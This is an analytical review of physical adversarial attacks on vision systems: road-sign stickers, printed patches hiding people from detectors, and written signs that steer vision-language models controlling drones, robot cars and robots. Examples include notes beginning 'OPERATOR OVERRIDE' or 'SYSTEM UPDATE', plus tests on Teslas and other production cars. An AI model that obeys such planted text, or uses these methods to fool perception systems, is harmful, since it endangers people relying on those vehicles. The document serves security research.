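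Eykholt and colleagues also tried other objects. The American classifier labelled the Right Turn sign with the altered arrow "Stop" in 11 of 15 images and gave another wrong label in the other four. The scores were low, however, and in one image "Stop" was the top label with a score of 0.13. They then put stickers on a microwave and a coffee mug and tested these on Inception v3, which they had not trained themselves. It labelled the microwave "phone" from 9 of 10 positions and the mug "cash machine" from 10 of 14. The weakness was therefore not limited to their own two small networks.

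The study has three main limits. First, the attacks were white-box. Eykholt and colleagues argued that an attacker could reverse-engineer a car's system to get a close copy of its model, but they left black-box attacks as an open question.

Second, somebody cropped every image by hand so that the sign appeared much as it had during the computation. The researchers later retested the art-like stickers with partly random crops that still contained most of the sign. The targeted success rate fell to 70% on the American classifier and 60% on the German one, but the classifiers still mislabeled the sign in 90% and 100% of cases, respectively. Loose cropping mostly reduced the attacker's control over which mistake the model made.

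Third, the experiments did not test any car's own recognition system. In the drive-by test, a phone in the car recorded video, and the researchers ran the classifier on it afterwards. They expected a real car to take a majority vote over several frames before acting, and a pattern that works in 84.8% of frames would usually win such a vote. But they did not test the vote or what a car would do after it.

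### How popular retellings differ

Both classifiers in this study had learned only road signs, so "green light" was not among the labels they could give. The researchers also never touched any car's software. The popular retellings in which stickers make a self-driving car mistake a stop sign for a green light, or a few strips of tape "hack" the car, therefore do not describe this study.

The researchers computed the colours and positions of the stickers for a particular classifier whose weights they knew. Calling the stickers "tape" is also misleading, because it suggests that any strips would work. Other teams later tested patterns on production cars, and those results have to be judged separately.

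Even the actual result, a stop sign labelled as a speed limit, would not necessarily cause an accident. A car might still stop because the stop was marked on a stored map, or brake for crossing traffic. It might also label the sign only if a detector had found it first, a point that researchers argued about publicly.

### Do the stickers fool a detector?

The argument started before the stop-sign study appeared, when Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) reported in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that July that patterns that deceived a detector in image files mostly stopped working when the camera moved. They had photographed real stop signs from a car, altered the pictures to deceive the YOLO detector, printed the cropped signs on A4 paper and photographed the prints from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. The prints were small, so these distances corresponded to viewing a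 real sign from a few metres away.

At 0.5 metres, YOLO detected 29% of the signs altered with a many-step method, compared with 65% of the clean prints. At 1.5 metres the figures were 27% and 28%, so the pattern had lost nearly all its effect. Lu and colleagues concluded that a car would misread an altered sign only from a small range of distances. Since it would read the sign correctly in most frames, it would usually make the right decision.

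The test was less decisive than this sounds, because YOLO missed 72% of even the clean prints at 1.5 metres, which left few detections for a pattern to prevent. Lu and colleagues also computed patterns on a road-sign classifier and ran YOLO on photographs of the printed signs. In this test, the one-step method worked better from farther away. YOLO detected 47% of the altered signs at 0.5 metres, compared with 67% of clean ones, but only 7% at 1.5 metres, compared with 30%. Lu and colleagues attributed this to the patterns being coarser and so easier to see from a distance. More importantly, none of the patterns was computed to work at several distances. Lu and colleagues asked whether such a pattern could exist, and RP2 and expectation over transformation soon provided ways to look for one.

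In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (October 2017), the same four researchers ran YOLO and Faster R-CNN on the stop-sign study's photographs and videos. Both detectors found the altered signs about as well as the real ones. Besides the cropping, the researchers pointed to the classifiers' small input images, 32 by 32 pixels, to explain why the detectors were harder to fool. Each YOLO prediction draws on at least 64 by 64 pixels, so an attacker probably has to change more of them. A detector also processes the area around the sign, and it places its boxes imprecisely, so the pattern keeps shifting within the box.

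The test with random crops partly addresses the point about shifting boxes, since the classifiers still mislabelled nearly all the signs, but it doesn't address the points about resolution and surroundings. A more basic reason the stickers failed is that Eykholt and colleagues had computed them on their own classifiers, while the two detectors were other models built for a different task. The October result therefore shows that the stickers did not transfer, but not what would happen if someone computed stickers on a detector. Lu and his co-authors wrote that nobody had yet shown a physical example that fooled a detector, but that detectors were not necessarily immune.

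Two replies followed within about two months. In one of them, *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers*, the stop-sign team (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) described two rectangular stickers, computed using YOLO v2, that went above and below the word "STOP". In their video, YOLO detected the sign only when the camera was close, which they argued would be too late for a car to brake safely. The note included few numbers.

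In 2018, Eykholt and colleagues tested stickers and a poster designed to hide a road sign from the object detector YOLO v2. The stickers hid the sign in 85.0% of indoor frames and 63.5% of outdoor frames. Against Faster R-CNN, a detector that was not used to design them, the rates were 58.9% indoors and 18.9% outdoors. When part of the sign was out of the picture, YOLO v2 detected it again in many frames, probably because one of the stickers was no longer visible. The poster, which covered the whole sign, did not have this problem.

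The researchers started filming only 30 feet from the sign, a distance that a car at 20 mph covers in about a second, so the videos can't show whether YOLO would have found the sign earlier, when a driver would normally begin to brake. The success rates also count every frame without a detected stop sign, including those in which the detector would have missed a clean one. The 2017 study had excluded such frames. The researchers stressed that they tested only a detector, not the whole system of a car or drone.

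The researchers also tried an appearing attack, which they called preliminary. They put copies of a computed sticker on a cupboard and an office wall and filmed them from within 10 feet. YOLO v2 wrongly detected stop signs in 25% to 79% of the frames, depending on the video. The effect varied with the size of the sticker, its surroundings and the movement of the camera.

Three of the four objectors wrote the other reply, *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*. They computed patterns covering a whole stop sign to deceive the detector Faster R-CNN, using frames from videos of a camera approaching real signs. The patterns worked well on image files. The researchers then printed three and filmed the signs while driving past. Two deceived the detector only occasionally. The third had a much more extreme pattern, and Faster R-CNN detected it in 78 of 209 frames (37%), compared with 151 of 205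 (74%) for a real sign nearby.

The researchers admitted that the third sign may have escaped detection partly because it didn't stand out well from the tree behind it. They also tried to confine the pattern to a small area of the sign, as a sticker would, but this worked only occasionally. They thought that a detector's search for bounding boxes provides some natural defence.

*ShapeShifter*, published in April 2018, describes a more convincing test. The researchers used the Faster R-CNN detector to design whole printed stop signs, changing only the red area so that people could still read the white letters. They designed one sign to be labelled "person" and another "sports ball", while the third had no target label. They placed each sign beside a real stop sign in a car park, then filmed the pair with a phone while driving towards them from about 200 feet away at 5 to 15 mph. The detector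 found the real sign in every frame. The table gives its results for the altered signs.

| Altered sign | Frames | "Stop sign" | Another label | Nothing detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aimed at "person" | 405 | 1 | 190 | 214 |
| Aimed at "sports ball" | 445 | 0 | 161 | 284 |
| Untargeted | 367 | 0 | 6 | 361 |

The signs almost always stopped the detector from reporting a stop sign, but they made it report the attacker's chosen object in fewer than half of the frames. The control was also much better than in the earlier tests, because the real sign stood in the same light and appeared in the same video.

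This success required strong, conspicuous patterns. Fainter versions of the "person" and "sports ball" signs produced the chosen label in only 13% and 27% of indoor photographs. The signs also depended on white-box access. Six of seven other detectors found a stop sign in all 15 photographs of the untargeted sign. The "person" sign transferred better, but unevenly, with one detector finding a stop sign in only 1 of 15 photographs and another in all 15.

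All the successful attacks in this dispute targeted general-purpose detectors that anyone could download. *Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2023), a survey, notes that the stop sign is the only road sign these detectors recognize. An attacker could therefore make them miss a stop sign or misclassify it as a ball, but not as a speed limit sign. The *ShapeShifter* team doubted that a safety-critical system would use a detector also trained to recognize objects such as sports balls.

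Lu and colleagues were right that the 2017 stickers did not fool standard detectors. They also doubted that any pattern could, but within a few months the replies showed that some patterns did. None of the replies demonstrated a small sticker that reliably fooled a detector whose weights the attacker had never seen.

### A turtle, a toaster and a teddy bear

Flat signs are convenient targets because a camera sees only one side of them. To show that a solid object could also deceive a classifier, Athalye and colleagues coloured a 3D-printed turtle and photographed it 100 times from many viewpoints. Inception v3 labelled it "rifle" in 82% of the photographs, gave another wrong label in 16% and recognised a turtle in 2%. They also coloured a printed baseball so that it would be classified as "espresso". The classifier gave that label in 59% of the photographs, gave another wrong label in 31%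 and recognised a baseball in 10%. It recognised both objects every time when they had ordinary colouring.

The researchers picked "rifle" at random, so the turtle doesn't show that image classifiers tend to mistake harmless objects for weapons. Legal writing about strikes on the wrong target has since used the example as a hypothetical. But the attack was white-box, meaning the researchers had access to the model's internals, and the model had to give one label to a picture in which the turtle was the main object, which is a different task from searching a landscape for targets.

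The turtle and stop sign attacks each need a pattern designed for a chosen object. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) made a round sticker meant to work next to any object. They digitally pasted it into many photographs at random positions, sizes and angles, adjusted it to raise the score for "toaster", and then printed it. The classifier VGG16 labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with a score of 97%. With the sticker on the table, it changed the label to "toaster" with a score of 99%.

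Brown and colleagues computed the best-known version of the patch on five classifiers together, including VGG16. They also computed a patch on four of the five and tested it on the fifth. It still worked, but it had to cover more of the image than a patch made for one known model and one picture would. As a control, they pasted in a picture of a real toaster the same size as the patch, which changed the label far less often. The classifier was therefore responding to the computed pattern and not just to a toaster's appearance. The printed patch also worked on a phone app they had not designed it for, but only if it filled a large part of the picture.

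Brown and colleagues think the patch works because a classifier must choose one label, even when a photograph contains several things. The network therefore learns to respond to the most prominent one, and the patch is more prominent to it than any real object. They expected a detector to report a toaster where the patch was and still find the banana. If so, a patch beside a truck would not hide the truck. However, anyone can print the pattern without knowing the scene, so it would be easy to distribute.

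Thys and colleagues tried to hide a person from a detector. This is harder than attacking a stop sign because people vary in clothing, shape and pose, and have no fixed spot for a pattern. The researchers used YOLO v2 to find the people in their photographs, then pasted the patch onto the middle of each person. Because this method needs no hand-made labels, an intruder with footage from the camera's location could tailor a patch to that scene, which the researchers presumed would make it work better.

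YOLO v2 still found 26% of people when the best patch was pasted onto them in image files. The researchers also printed the patch on a board and filmed people holding it. They judged that it worked quite well, but they published no count of frames. In most of the pasted images where the patch failed, it was off-centre on the person, and the same seemed to be true of the printed board. Paint on a truck stays in place, but its position within the detector's box will change as a drone flies round the truck.

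### Repetitions on newer detectors

Developers have replaced YOLO v2 several times since these experiments. Researchers report that printed patches also disrupt its successors, though they tend to work mostly with image files and add only small physical tests.

*Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) tested a patch on a pedestrian in front of a moving car. The researchers printed the patch on a sheet of A4 paper, attached it to the person's chest and filmed from the car as it approached. When the person held a blank sheet, YOLOv4-tiny detected them with a confidence above 0.9. With the patch, it missed them for more than two seconds without a break, from a distance of 4 metres until the car reached them. That is long enough to matter, and averaging over several frames would not have helped. But the car can't have been travelling faster than about 7 km/h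 on average over those 4 metres. YOLOv4-tiny is also a reduced model for devices with little computing power, and a larger one might do better. Small drones may well carry reduced models for the same reason. The comparison with a blank sheet also doesn't show how effective a random pattern would have been.

A patch's reported success rate also depends on what the researchers count as hidden. *DisPatch* (2025), a study of a defence, includes a new physical test of a person-hiding patch computed on the same pedestrian photographs that Thys and colleagues used. The researchers printed the patch at 12 by 12 inches, attached it to a person and filmed indoors, in outdoor light and in shade. They ran YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN on 600 frames. They counted an attack as successful unless the detector produced a box with a confidence above 0.9 that also overlapped sufficiently with the correct box. The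 area shared by the two boxes, divided by the total area they covered, had to be above 0.5.

Under this rule, a person the detector finds with 0.85 confidence counts as hidden. Thys and colleagues used a threshold of 0.4, and the *ShapeShifter* team used 0.3. A security camera or drone set to either threshold would still report that person. The newer test would therefore produce higher success rates than the older ones even if the patch had the same effect.

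*Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) reports a test of a printed patch on bottles. The researchers computed the patch entirely in simulation, without access to the inner workings of the detector, YOLOv5. They reported results for four conditions, all at about half a metre. Without the patch, YOLOv5 detected a bottle with a confidence above 0.90. With it, the detector labelled the original bottle "chair" from the front and "tvmonitor" from a slight angle. It still labelled two bottles not used to compute the patch "bottle", with confidences of 0.41 and 0.81, but put the box in the wrong place.

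The researchers counted all four results as errors, which is fair for a detector that has to locate objects precisely. But the last two would be failures for an attacker who wants to hide something, because an operator who saw a badly placed box labelled "truck" would still know to look there. The detectors date from 2018 to 2020 or earlier, so even the newer tests used models much older than current ones.

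## Controlled experiments on models that also read text

The classifiers and detectors in the road-sign experiments could only choose among fixed labels. A vision-language model takes a picture and a question or instruction in ordinary language, and answers in words. It can describe a street, compare two roofs as landing sites or write a plan for a robot. Researchers have used such models to control experimental robots, cars and drones, and an attacker may be able to influence these machines by writing on a piece of paper.

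This is possible because a language model processes the picture and the operator's words together to generate its answer. A vision encoder first turns the picture into lists of numbers, and another component does the same with the words. If the picture contains writing, some of its meaning reaches the language model along with the operator's instruction, and the model cannot reliably distinguish one from the other. By contrast, the 2017 stop-sign classifier would have processed the word "proceed" only as black and white shapes.

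### The apple and the iPod

Researchers first showed the effect in 2021 on OpenAI's CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches each of several written labels. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) examined units inside CLIP that respond to one idea in many forms. According to OpenAI, a "finance" unit responded both to piggy banks and to the characters "$$$". The researchers used those characters to make CLIP label a dog a piggy bank. In the best-known example, reported by Gizmodo, they taped a piece of paper reading "iPod" to an apple, and CLIP labelled it an iPod with more confidence than it had shown in the correct label. OpenAI called this a typographic attack and noted that it requires only pen and paper.

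CLIP could give only one label, and the picture contained the word "iPod", so the mistake doesn't show that the model failed to detect the apple. The blog post *Pixels still beat text* reports that small computed changes to the pixels also flipped CLIP's label very easily.

*SCAM* (2025) tested many models on photographs of objects with misleading labels attached. The average drop in accuracy across 99 models was 26%, according to *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of household robots. The accuracy of one of OpenAI's CLIP models fell from 99.1% to 40.1%. With the labels attached, models of the same design trained on other image collections scored up to 74.9%, and a model from the related SigLIP family scored 86.5%, so the vulnerability depends heavily on training.

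### Signs that steer robots, cars and drones

Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, tested whether signs could change the commands that a model gives to a vehicle. They used GPT-4o and a smaller open model, InternVL2.5, on three tasks, and inserted the signs into the pictures digitally:

- A drone has to make an emergency landing on one of two roofs, and the attacker puts a sign on the crowded one.
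- A drone program called CloudTrack searches for a police car. A detector finds the cars, and the vision-language model checks which one fits the description. The attacker puts the words "POLICE SANTA CRUZ" on a civilian car.
- A driving program, DriveLM, chooses an action from street photographs, and a sign tells the car to proceed or turn when it should brake.

The researchers also printed signs for a small real robot car whose path was blocked by another robot. An attack succeeded if the model gave the answer the attacker wanted. For the three digital tasks, the table gives results on pictures that they had not used to design the signs.

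| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Drone search | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Driving | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Robot car, sign on the obstacle | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Robot car, sign to the side | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

GPT-4o hardly ever made these mistakes without a sign. InternVL made them fairly often even without one, so the signs' success rates against it overstate their effect. In the driving task, the signs made its mistakes only about 18 percentage points more frequent.

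The researchers scored photographs from the robot car's camera, so the car's rates count commands to drive on, not collisions. In one case GPT-4o's explanation mentioned that the car might hit something, then cited the sign as evidence that it was safe to move. In a simulation where the drone flew and landed, a sign reading "Safe to land" diverted it to a debris-covered roof in 92% of runs. Without the sign, it always chose the clear roof.

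The police-car attack resembles an ordinary decoy, since a person might also mistake a car marked "Police Santa Cruz" for a police car. The robot-car sign is less like a decoy, since few people would drive into an obstacle because it had "Proceed onward" written on it.

In *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models* (2026), Ling, Hu and colleagues placed written instructions in front of a real ground vehicle. Six models, all from 2024, gave the attacker's navigation command in 80% to 98% of tests. The researchers counted an attack as successful whenever a target word appeared in the model's output. This measure is reasonable when the model can only give commands such as "stop", but in their simulated question-answering tests, a model that only reported the sign's wording could also count as deceived.

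In *Extended to Reality*, Li and Chen (2026) used a stricter measure and counted such reports as failures. They wrote instructions on whiteboards and other objects in an office, a home and a suburban street, telling the model, for example, to describe the place as a library. The instructions misled GPT-4o-mini in 55.8% of 216 pictures and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 52.3%. The models only described scenes and did not control a vehicle.

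A sign stops working when the model can no longer read it. In Ling and colleagues' tests, the signs' success rate against GPT-4o fell from 93% at 1 metre to 36% at 5 metres, and to 12% at a viewing angle of 60 degrees. Larger letters would extend the range, but a drone usually first sees a vehicle from much farther than 5 metres.

### Patches on models that output movements

Vision-language-action models output a robot's movements. *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2024) describes how the model generates a series of tokens and software converts each into one of a fixed set of movement steps. A patch in the camera's view can change the tokens, and therefore the movement.

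Developers often build these models by retraining a general model on robot data, so the general model is an obvious surrogate for an attacker to use. *Manipulation Facing Threats* (2024) compares attackers with four levels of knowledge. The least informed has only the general model, 5,000 everyday photographs and 200 general questions. The most informed has the robot's own model and pictures of the robot's tasks.

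Later studies relax other conditions. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) presents a single patch designed to transfer to robot models that the attacker cannot access. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, by Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), the attacker can use only the first part of a robot's run to compute a fixed patch for the rest. The patch significantly reduced the robot's success at its tasks in simulation and in the real world.

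Two other methods give the attacker more control over the error. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) describes natural-looking patches that push the robot towards a movement the attacker chooses. The black-box version submits pictures and instructions to the model and observes the movements it outputs. In *One Patch, Many Policies* (2026), the position of the patch determines which object the robot fails to handle, so the attacker doesn't need a new pattern for each object.

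These studies mostly concern robots that pick up and move things at close range, and provide little evidence of how a patch would work when seen from the air. Physical testing also varies. The survey *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) lists physical tests for TRAP, a patch that alters the reasoning some of these models write out before moving, but only simulation for PINA, an attack on navigation.

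### Signs compared with computed patches

A sign should require less knowledge of the model than a computed patch, because the attacker doesn't need the weights. The experiments mostly support this, but several of the attackers still knew a good deal about their targets. Burbano and colleagues let the attacker query the target model and see its operator's instructions. A second language model proposed wordings, and a search program chose among them and adjusted the colours.

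On the landing task with GPT-4o, this search raised the success rate of well-worded text from 25.5% in plain colours to 72.8% in optimised colours. Poorly worded text in optimised colours succeeded in only 6.3% of cases. Ling and colleagues allowed the attacker no queries, but they assumed that the attacker might know the name the operator had given the model, since models were more likely to follow text that matched it.

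Burbano and colleagues also computed a patch for the landing task with full access to another model, LLaVA-1.6. It succeeded in 10% of cases when it covered 5.5% of the picture and in 40% when it covered 64%. The signs succeeded much more often although they were made with less access, but they were tested on different models. A better patch may be possible, because the researchers optimised this one only for LLaVA's final answer, although the model wrote out its reasoning first.

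It is less clear whether signs carry over between models more easily. Burbano and colleagues use "transferability" to mean success on new pictures, not on new models. Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) test this more directly in *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*. They photographed 20 printed notes on a table below a robot's camera, gave the pictures to three models and told them to put a fruit in the blue basket. The models produced plans, but no robot arm carried them out.

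The notes succeeded in 27.0% of trials with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Qwen3-VL-32B. A neutral note ("Have a nice day!") never caused the errors. Neither did labels such as "Default fruit basket", probably because the operator had already specified where the fruit should go. Notes that claimed authority worked best. One beginning "OPERATOR OVERRIDE" succeeded in 80% of trials on average across the three models. Results for one beginning "SYSTEM UPDATE" varied more, with success in 86% of trials with GPT-4o, 68% with Gemini and 2% with Qwen. Some wordings therefore work well across models, while others depend on the model almost as much as a computed pattern does.

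Computed patches can also transfer between models. In *PhysPatch*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2025) computed patches on public image encoders and inserted them digitally into 992 street scenes, aiming to make the models report a stop sign. The patches succeeded 40.3% of the time with GPT-4o, more often than the average note in the basket experiment but much less often than the best ones. The tasks are too different for a closer comparison.

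The main drawback of a sign is that people can read it. A foreign language may help conceal the message, and Burbano and colleagues used signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English to make GPT-4o choose a left turn. Switching languages can lower the success rate, by an amount that varies greatly between models. In Ling and colleagues' tests, using Chinese instead of English lowered it from 95% to 88% with GPT-4o, but from 98% to 19% with GPT-4 Turbo.

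### Whether newer models resist patches better

In *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026) compared six detectors with five vision-language models small enough to run on a vehicle. They computed a white-box patch for each model and pasted it digitally onto pictures of people. To exclude errors caused merely by covering part of the body, they counted only pictures in which the model still located the person behind a plain grey square.

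The patches succeeded in 18.2% to 78.3% of cases against the detectors and in 9.2% to 57.7% against the vision-language models. A model's size did not reliably predict its resistance. MiniCPM-V 4.6, with 1.3 billion weights, was the most resistant, while the patch for PaliGemma 2, with 3 billion, succeeded in 55.2% of cases. Of two YOLO detectors of equal size, the newer was more resistant, but its patch still succeeded in 65.3% of cases, compared with 78.3% for the older one.

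The patches that Liang and colleagues computed for the vision-language models contained shapes resembling text, so patches and signs may not be clearly distinct. When a patch succeeded against YOLO, the model usually drew no box around the person. Qwen3-VL-2B instead nearly always drew a box in the wrong place, and it gave no confidence value to help downstream software detect the error.

Some of the test photographs showed people in shirts printed with patterns that other researchers had computed to fool older detectors. Those patterns no longer worked, and every model found at least 95% of the people. When Liang and colleagues pasted new patches onto the same photographs, both YOLO detectors failed on every person they had located with the grey square in place.

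Guo and colleagues' patches worked less well on some larger models. The success rate was 40.3% with GPT-4o, 26.1% with the newer GPT-4.1 and 14.5% with Claude Sonnet 4. Two older patch methods never exceeded 9% on these models. However, Llama 3.2, with 90 billion weights, was about as vulnerable (37.2%) as the much smaller LLaVA-1.6 (38.4%). Because the researchers computed all the patches on surrogate models, a low rate may only mean that the target is unlike the surrogates. An attacker with full access to Claude Sonnet 4 might do much better.

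Models that are better at reading may even be more vulnerable to written signs. Ling and colleagues suggest that Claude 3.5 Haiku resisted their signs because it was worse at reading text in pictures. But Qwen3-VL-32B, which is newer than GPT-4o, followed far fewer of the basket notes. Samarakoon and colleagues think it mostly overlooked them, in which case a more prominent note might work. In a fifth of the failed attacks, however, its explanation mentioned the note and rejected it. All the large models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier.

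### What the drone tests leave open

The drone programs in these experiments were research systems running in simulation. Burbano and colleagues did not test a military drone, though the US Air Force's research office helped fund their work. Their results do not show whether any deployed drone uses a vision-language model. They stress that their attacks only work on systems that include one. A drone that only follows a stored image of its target, like those the Institute for the Study of War describes, has no language model to act on a written instruction.

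## Tests on cars and cameras sold to the public

Tests on finished products are usually black-box tests, because makers of cars and security cameras keep their recognition software secret. Researchers mostly see only what the product does, such as which speed limit it shows on the dashboard, and not its model's output for each frame.

### Two early tests on Teslas

*Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), by the Chinese technology company Tencent's Keen Security Lab, describes attacks on Tesla's driver-assistance system. The test car was a Model S 75 with Autopilot hardware version 2.5 and software version 2018.6.1. The researchers had broken into the car's computer, so they could feed it pictures and read the neural network's scores. They could not read the network itself, parts of which existed only as compiled code, so they treated it as a black box. Someone reusing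 their road stickers would not need to break into a car.

The researchers tried to make the software miss real lane lines and detect false ones. To erase a real line, they had to surround it with patches that they thought a driver could hardly miss, and they concluded that this part of the software was robust. Creating a false line was much easier. When they added three small squares to a camera image, the software reported a lane with high confidence. They then put a few small stickers on the ground at a junction, and the car, while steering itself, followed them into the oncoming lane.

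The researchers suspected that Tesla had trained the network on many broken and partly covered lines, which would explain why it was so hard to erase one. That training might also explain the false lane, since a network that has learned to fill gaps in a worn line may also join three squares into a line. The paper doesn't describe any search for the best shape or position for the squares, so they may have been closer to a decoy than to a computed pattern. It also doesn't give the number of test runs.

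The lab's other target was the automatic wipers. The car detected rain with a camera instead of a conventional rain sensor, and a network scored from 0 to 1 how likely the windscreen was to be wet. The researchers started with 50 random noise patterns, had the car score each one, and shifted them step by step towards the best they had found. This raised the score of one picture of a dry windscreen from 0.01 to 0.82. They could not reproduce such fine noise on a real object, so they showed coarser patterns on a television screen, again used the car's scores to improve them, and eventually set off the wipers.

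Tencent Keen Security Lab also published Tesla's replies. Tesla objected that the television had stood directly in front of the windscreen, a situation drivers would not face. It did not consider the road stickers a real-world concern either, because a driver can override Autopilot at any time and should be ready to. Tesla did not mention a change to the recognition software in either reply. The Register (2019) reported that Tesla seemed to have patched the flaws, but the fixes Tesla listed were for a separate attack, in which the lab took over the car's steering with a gamepad.

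A year later, McAfee's *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) described a simpler attack on older hardware. The security company tested a 2016 Tesla Model S and Model X, both with first-generation Autopilot hardware and Mobileye's EyeQ3 camera system. Its researchers developed stickers using their own sign classifier, then found that the stickers made the Teslas' cameras read a 35 mph sign as 85. They then tried fewer stickers, and the error persisted even with a single strip of black tape, about two inches long, that extended the middle of the "3".

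The result with the strip of tape weakens the case that a computed pattern had transferred from McAfee's classifier to the Mobileye camera. Stickers in random places had caused no errors on the classifier, so their exact position mattered there. The camera misread the sign even when the pattern was reduced to plain tape, and the original stickers may have worked on it only because they also changed the shape of the "3". Mobileye argued that the altered sign would also mislead a person, according to MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour*. McAfee wrote that many people who saw the sign did not notice any alteration. Neither company cited a test with drivers.

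After the camera misread a sign, the driver still had to double-tap a lever to switch on adaptive cruise control, which set the target speed to the limit the camera had read. Only the first version of that feature seemed to allow this. The car then began to accelerate towards 85 mph, and the tester braked well before it got there. Beene (2020), in *The score was Tesla 0, electrical tape 1*, quotes McAfee's head of threat research, who thought a real attack "quite improbable" until cars were truly autonomous.

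McAfee had informed Tesla and Mobileye in the autumn of 2019. MIT Technology Review reported that Tesla acknowledged the findings but said it would not fix that generation of hardware. Mobileye replied that it had designed the system to assist a human driver, and that autonomous cars would also rely on maps and other data. A newer Mobileye camera in a 2020 car did not make the mistake, though McAfee describes its testing of that car as very limited.

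### Three published attacks on four recent cars

Both tests involved a single make of car, and neither was designed to show how often a published attack works on products in general. In February 2025, Wang and colleagues reported finding only two earlier studies that had tried hiding or appearing attacks with printed signs on production cars. *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2022) used one car and did not give its model. Sato, Yue and colleagues (2024) tried an appearing attack on one Tesla model. Both teams tested each pattern once.

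Wang and colleagues borrowed or rented four cars from model years 2023 and 2024. They list five models (Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson) but do not say which four they tested, by agreement with the manufacturers. One car could display only stop signs, two could display only speed limits, and one could display both.

Wang and colleagues chose the three hiding attacks that had already transferred between models in physical tests: the 2018 version of RP2, the attack by Zhao and colleagues, and the one by Jia and colleagues. None of the original teams had released their code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt the attacks with the teams' advice. On the models that the original papers had attacked directly, the rebuilt versions worked about as well as the originals or better. They then computed each attack on two surrogate models, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN,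 for a stop sign and a 25 mph sign. The three attacks, two surrogate models and five pairings of car and sign made 30 combinations.

The tests took place on the empty roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. Each car approached the sign at 5 mph from about 50 metres away, three times for each combination. An attack succeeded if the dashboard did not show the sign when the driver needed it, which meant before the car passed a stop sign or as it passed a speed limit sign. Without a pattern, every car displayed every sign it supported in all three runs.

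Only 2 of the 30 combinations worked, but they worked every time. They were RP2 computed on Faster R-CNN and Zhao and colleagues' attack computed on YOLO v5. Both hid the stop sign from the same car, the one that could display both stop signs and speed limits. Both attacks failed when the surrogates were swapped, and neither hid the speed limit sign from that car.

The overall success rate was therefore 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transfer in the three original papers. The two figures measure slightly different things, because the older one comes from research models and the newer one from what cars displayed. Jia and colleagues' attack had the highest published transfer rate, 89.8%, but hid nothing from any of the four cars. RP2 had the lowest, 18.9%, and was one of the two attacks that worked. An army choosing a pattern by its published transfer rate could easily choose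 one that fails in practice.

Wang and colleagues could not establish why that one car was so vulnerable to two of the patterns. They suggest that its maker may have tuned the software to avoid false alarms or been slow to adopt newer models. They ruled out stored maps as the reason for the 28 failures, since no map would show a temporary sign on a roof.

The slow speed on the roof probably made the attacks harder, because the software had far more time to detect the sign. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 mph, and less than 4 at 30 mph. The measure of success was also strict. An attack counted as a failure even if the stop sign appeared on the dashboard only at the last moment, when a car at normal speed might have been too close to stop.

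Three runs are also too few to rule out a weak effect. An attack that works in one pass out of five will fail three times in a row about half the time, so some of the 28 attacks that failed may work occasionally. Testing each car already took more than two hours, and the researchers worried that the light would change during a longer test. They had no data for rain, dusk or night.

They estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This seems high, because it counts every car sold by the five brands, one of which they did not test. They also did not test the cars against appearing attacks, or against attacks that turn one sign into another, as McAfee's tape did.

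### Why a stored sign is hard to hide

While looking for the cause of the low success rate, the researchers noticed that the dashboard could keep showing a sign after the camera had lost sight of it. They parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, hid the sign for 20 to 60 seconds and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars responded in every run as if the sign were still there. Ordinary tracking software typically drops an object within about three seconds of losing sight of it. These three cars stored the sign's type and position until they had passed the spot, which Wang and colleagues call spatial memorization.

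In such a car, one correct detection at any point of the approach is enough to defeat a hiding attack. An appearing attack benefits from the same design, because the software also stores a false sign after a single detection. Suppose the approach consists of m moments, each long enough for the software to store a sign, and the attack succeeds at them with probabilities f₁, f₂ and so on up to fₘ. Then

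hiding succeeds with probability f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ

appearing succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − fₘ)

A hiding attack that must work at ten moments, with a 90% chance at each, succeeds with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. An appearing attack with the same chance at each moment needs to work only once, so its probability of failure is one in ten billion. If its chance at each moment were only 10%, it would still succeed about 65% of the time.

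This simplification treats the moments as independent, but the light and the angle barely change from one moment to the next, so a pattern that works at 20 metres will probably also work at 19. If the moments were perfectly linked, both attacks would succeed 90% of the time. Real approaches fall between these extremes.

It also matters when the failures occur. If a hiding attack never works in the first half of the approach and always works in the second, its average success rate is 50%, but the attack fails because the car has already stored the sign. Wang and colleagues recalculated the success rates of the three hiding attacks to account for this. They printed the signs and tested them outdoors over the last 30 metres of the approach, on the models for which they had computed the patterns, and assumed speeds of 25 to 35 mph.

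| Hiding attack | Average over all distances | Worst five-metre stretch | Whole approach (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 10.0% | 6.6% |
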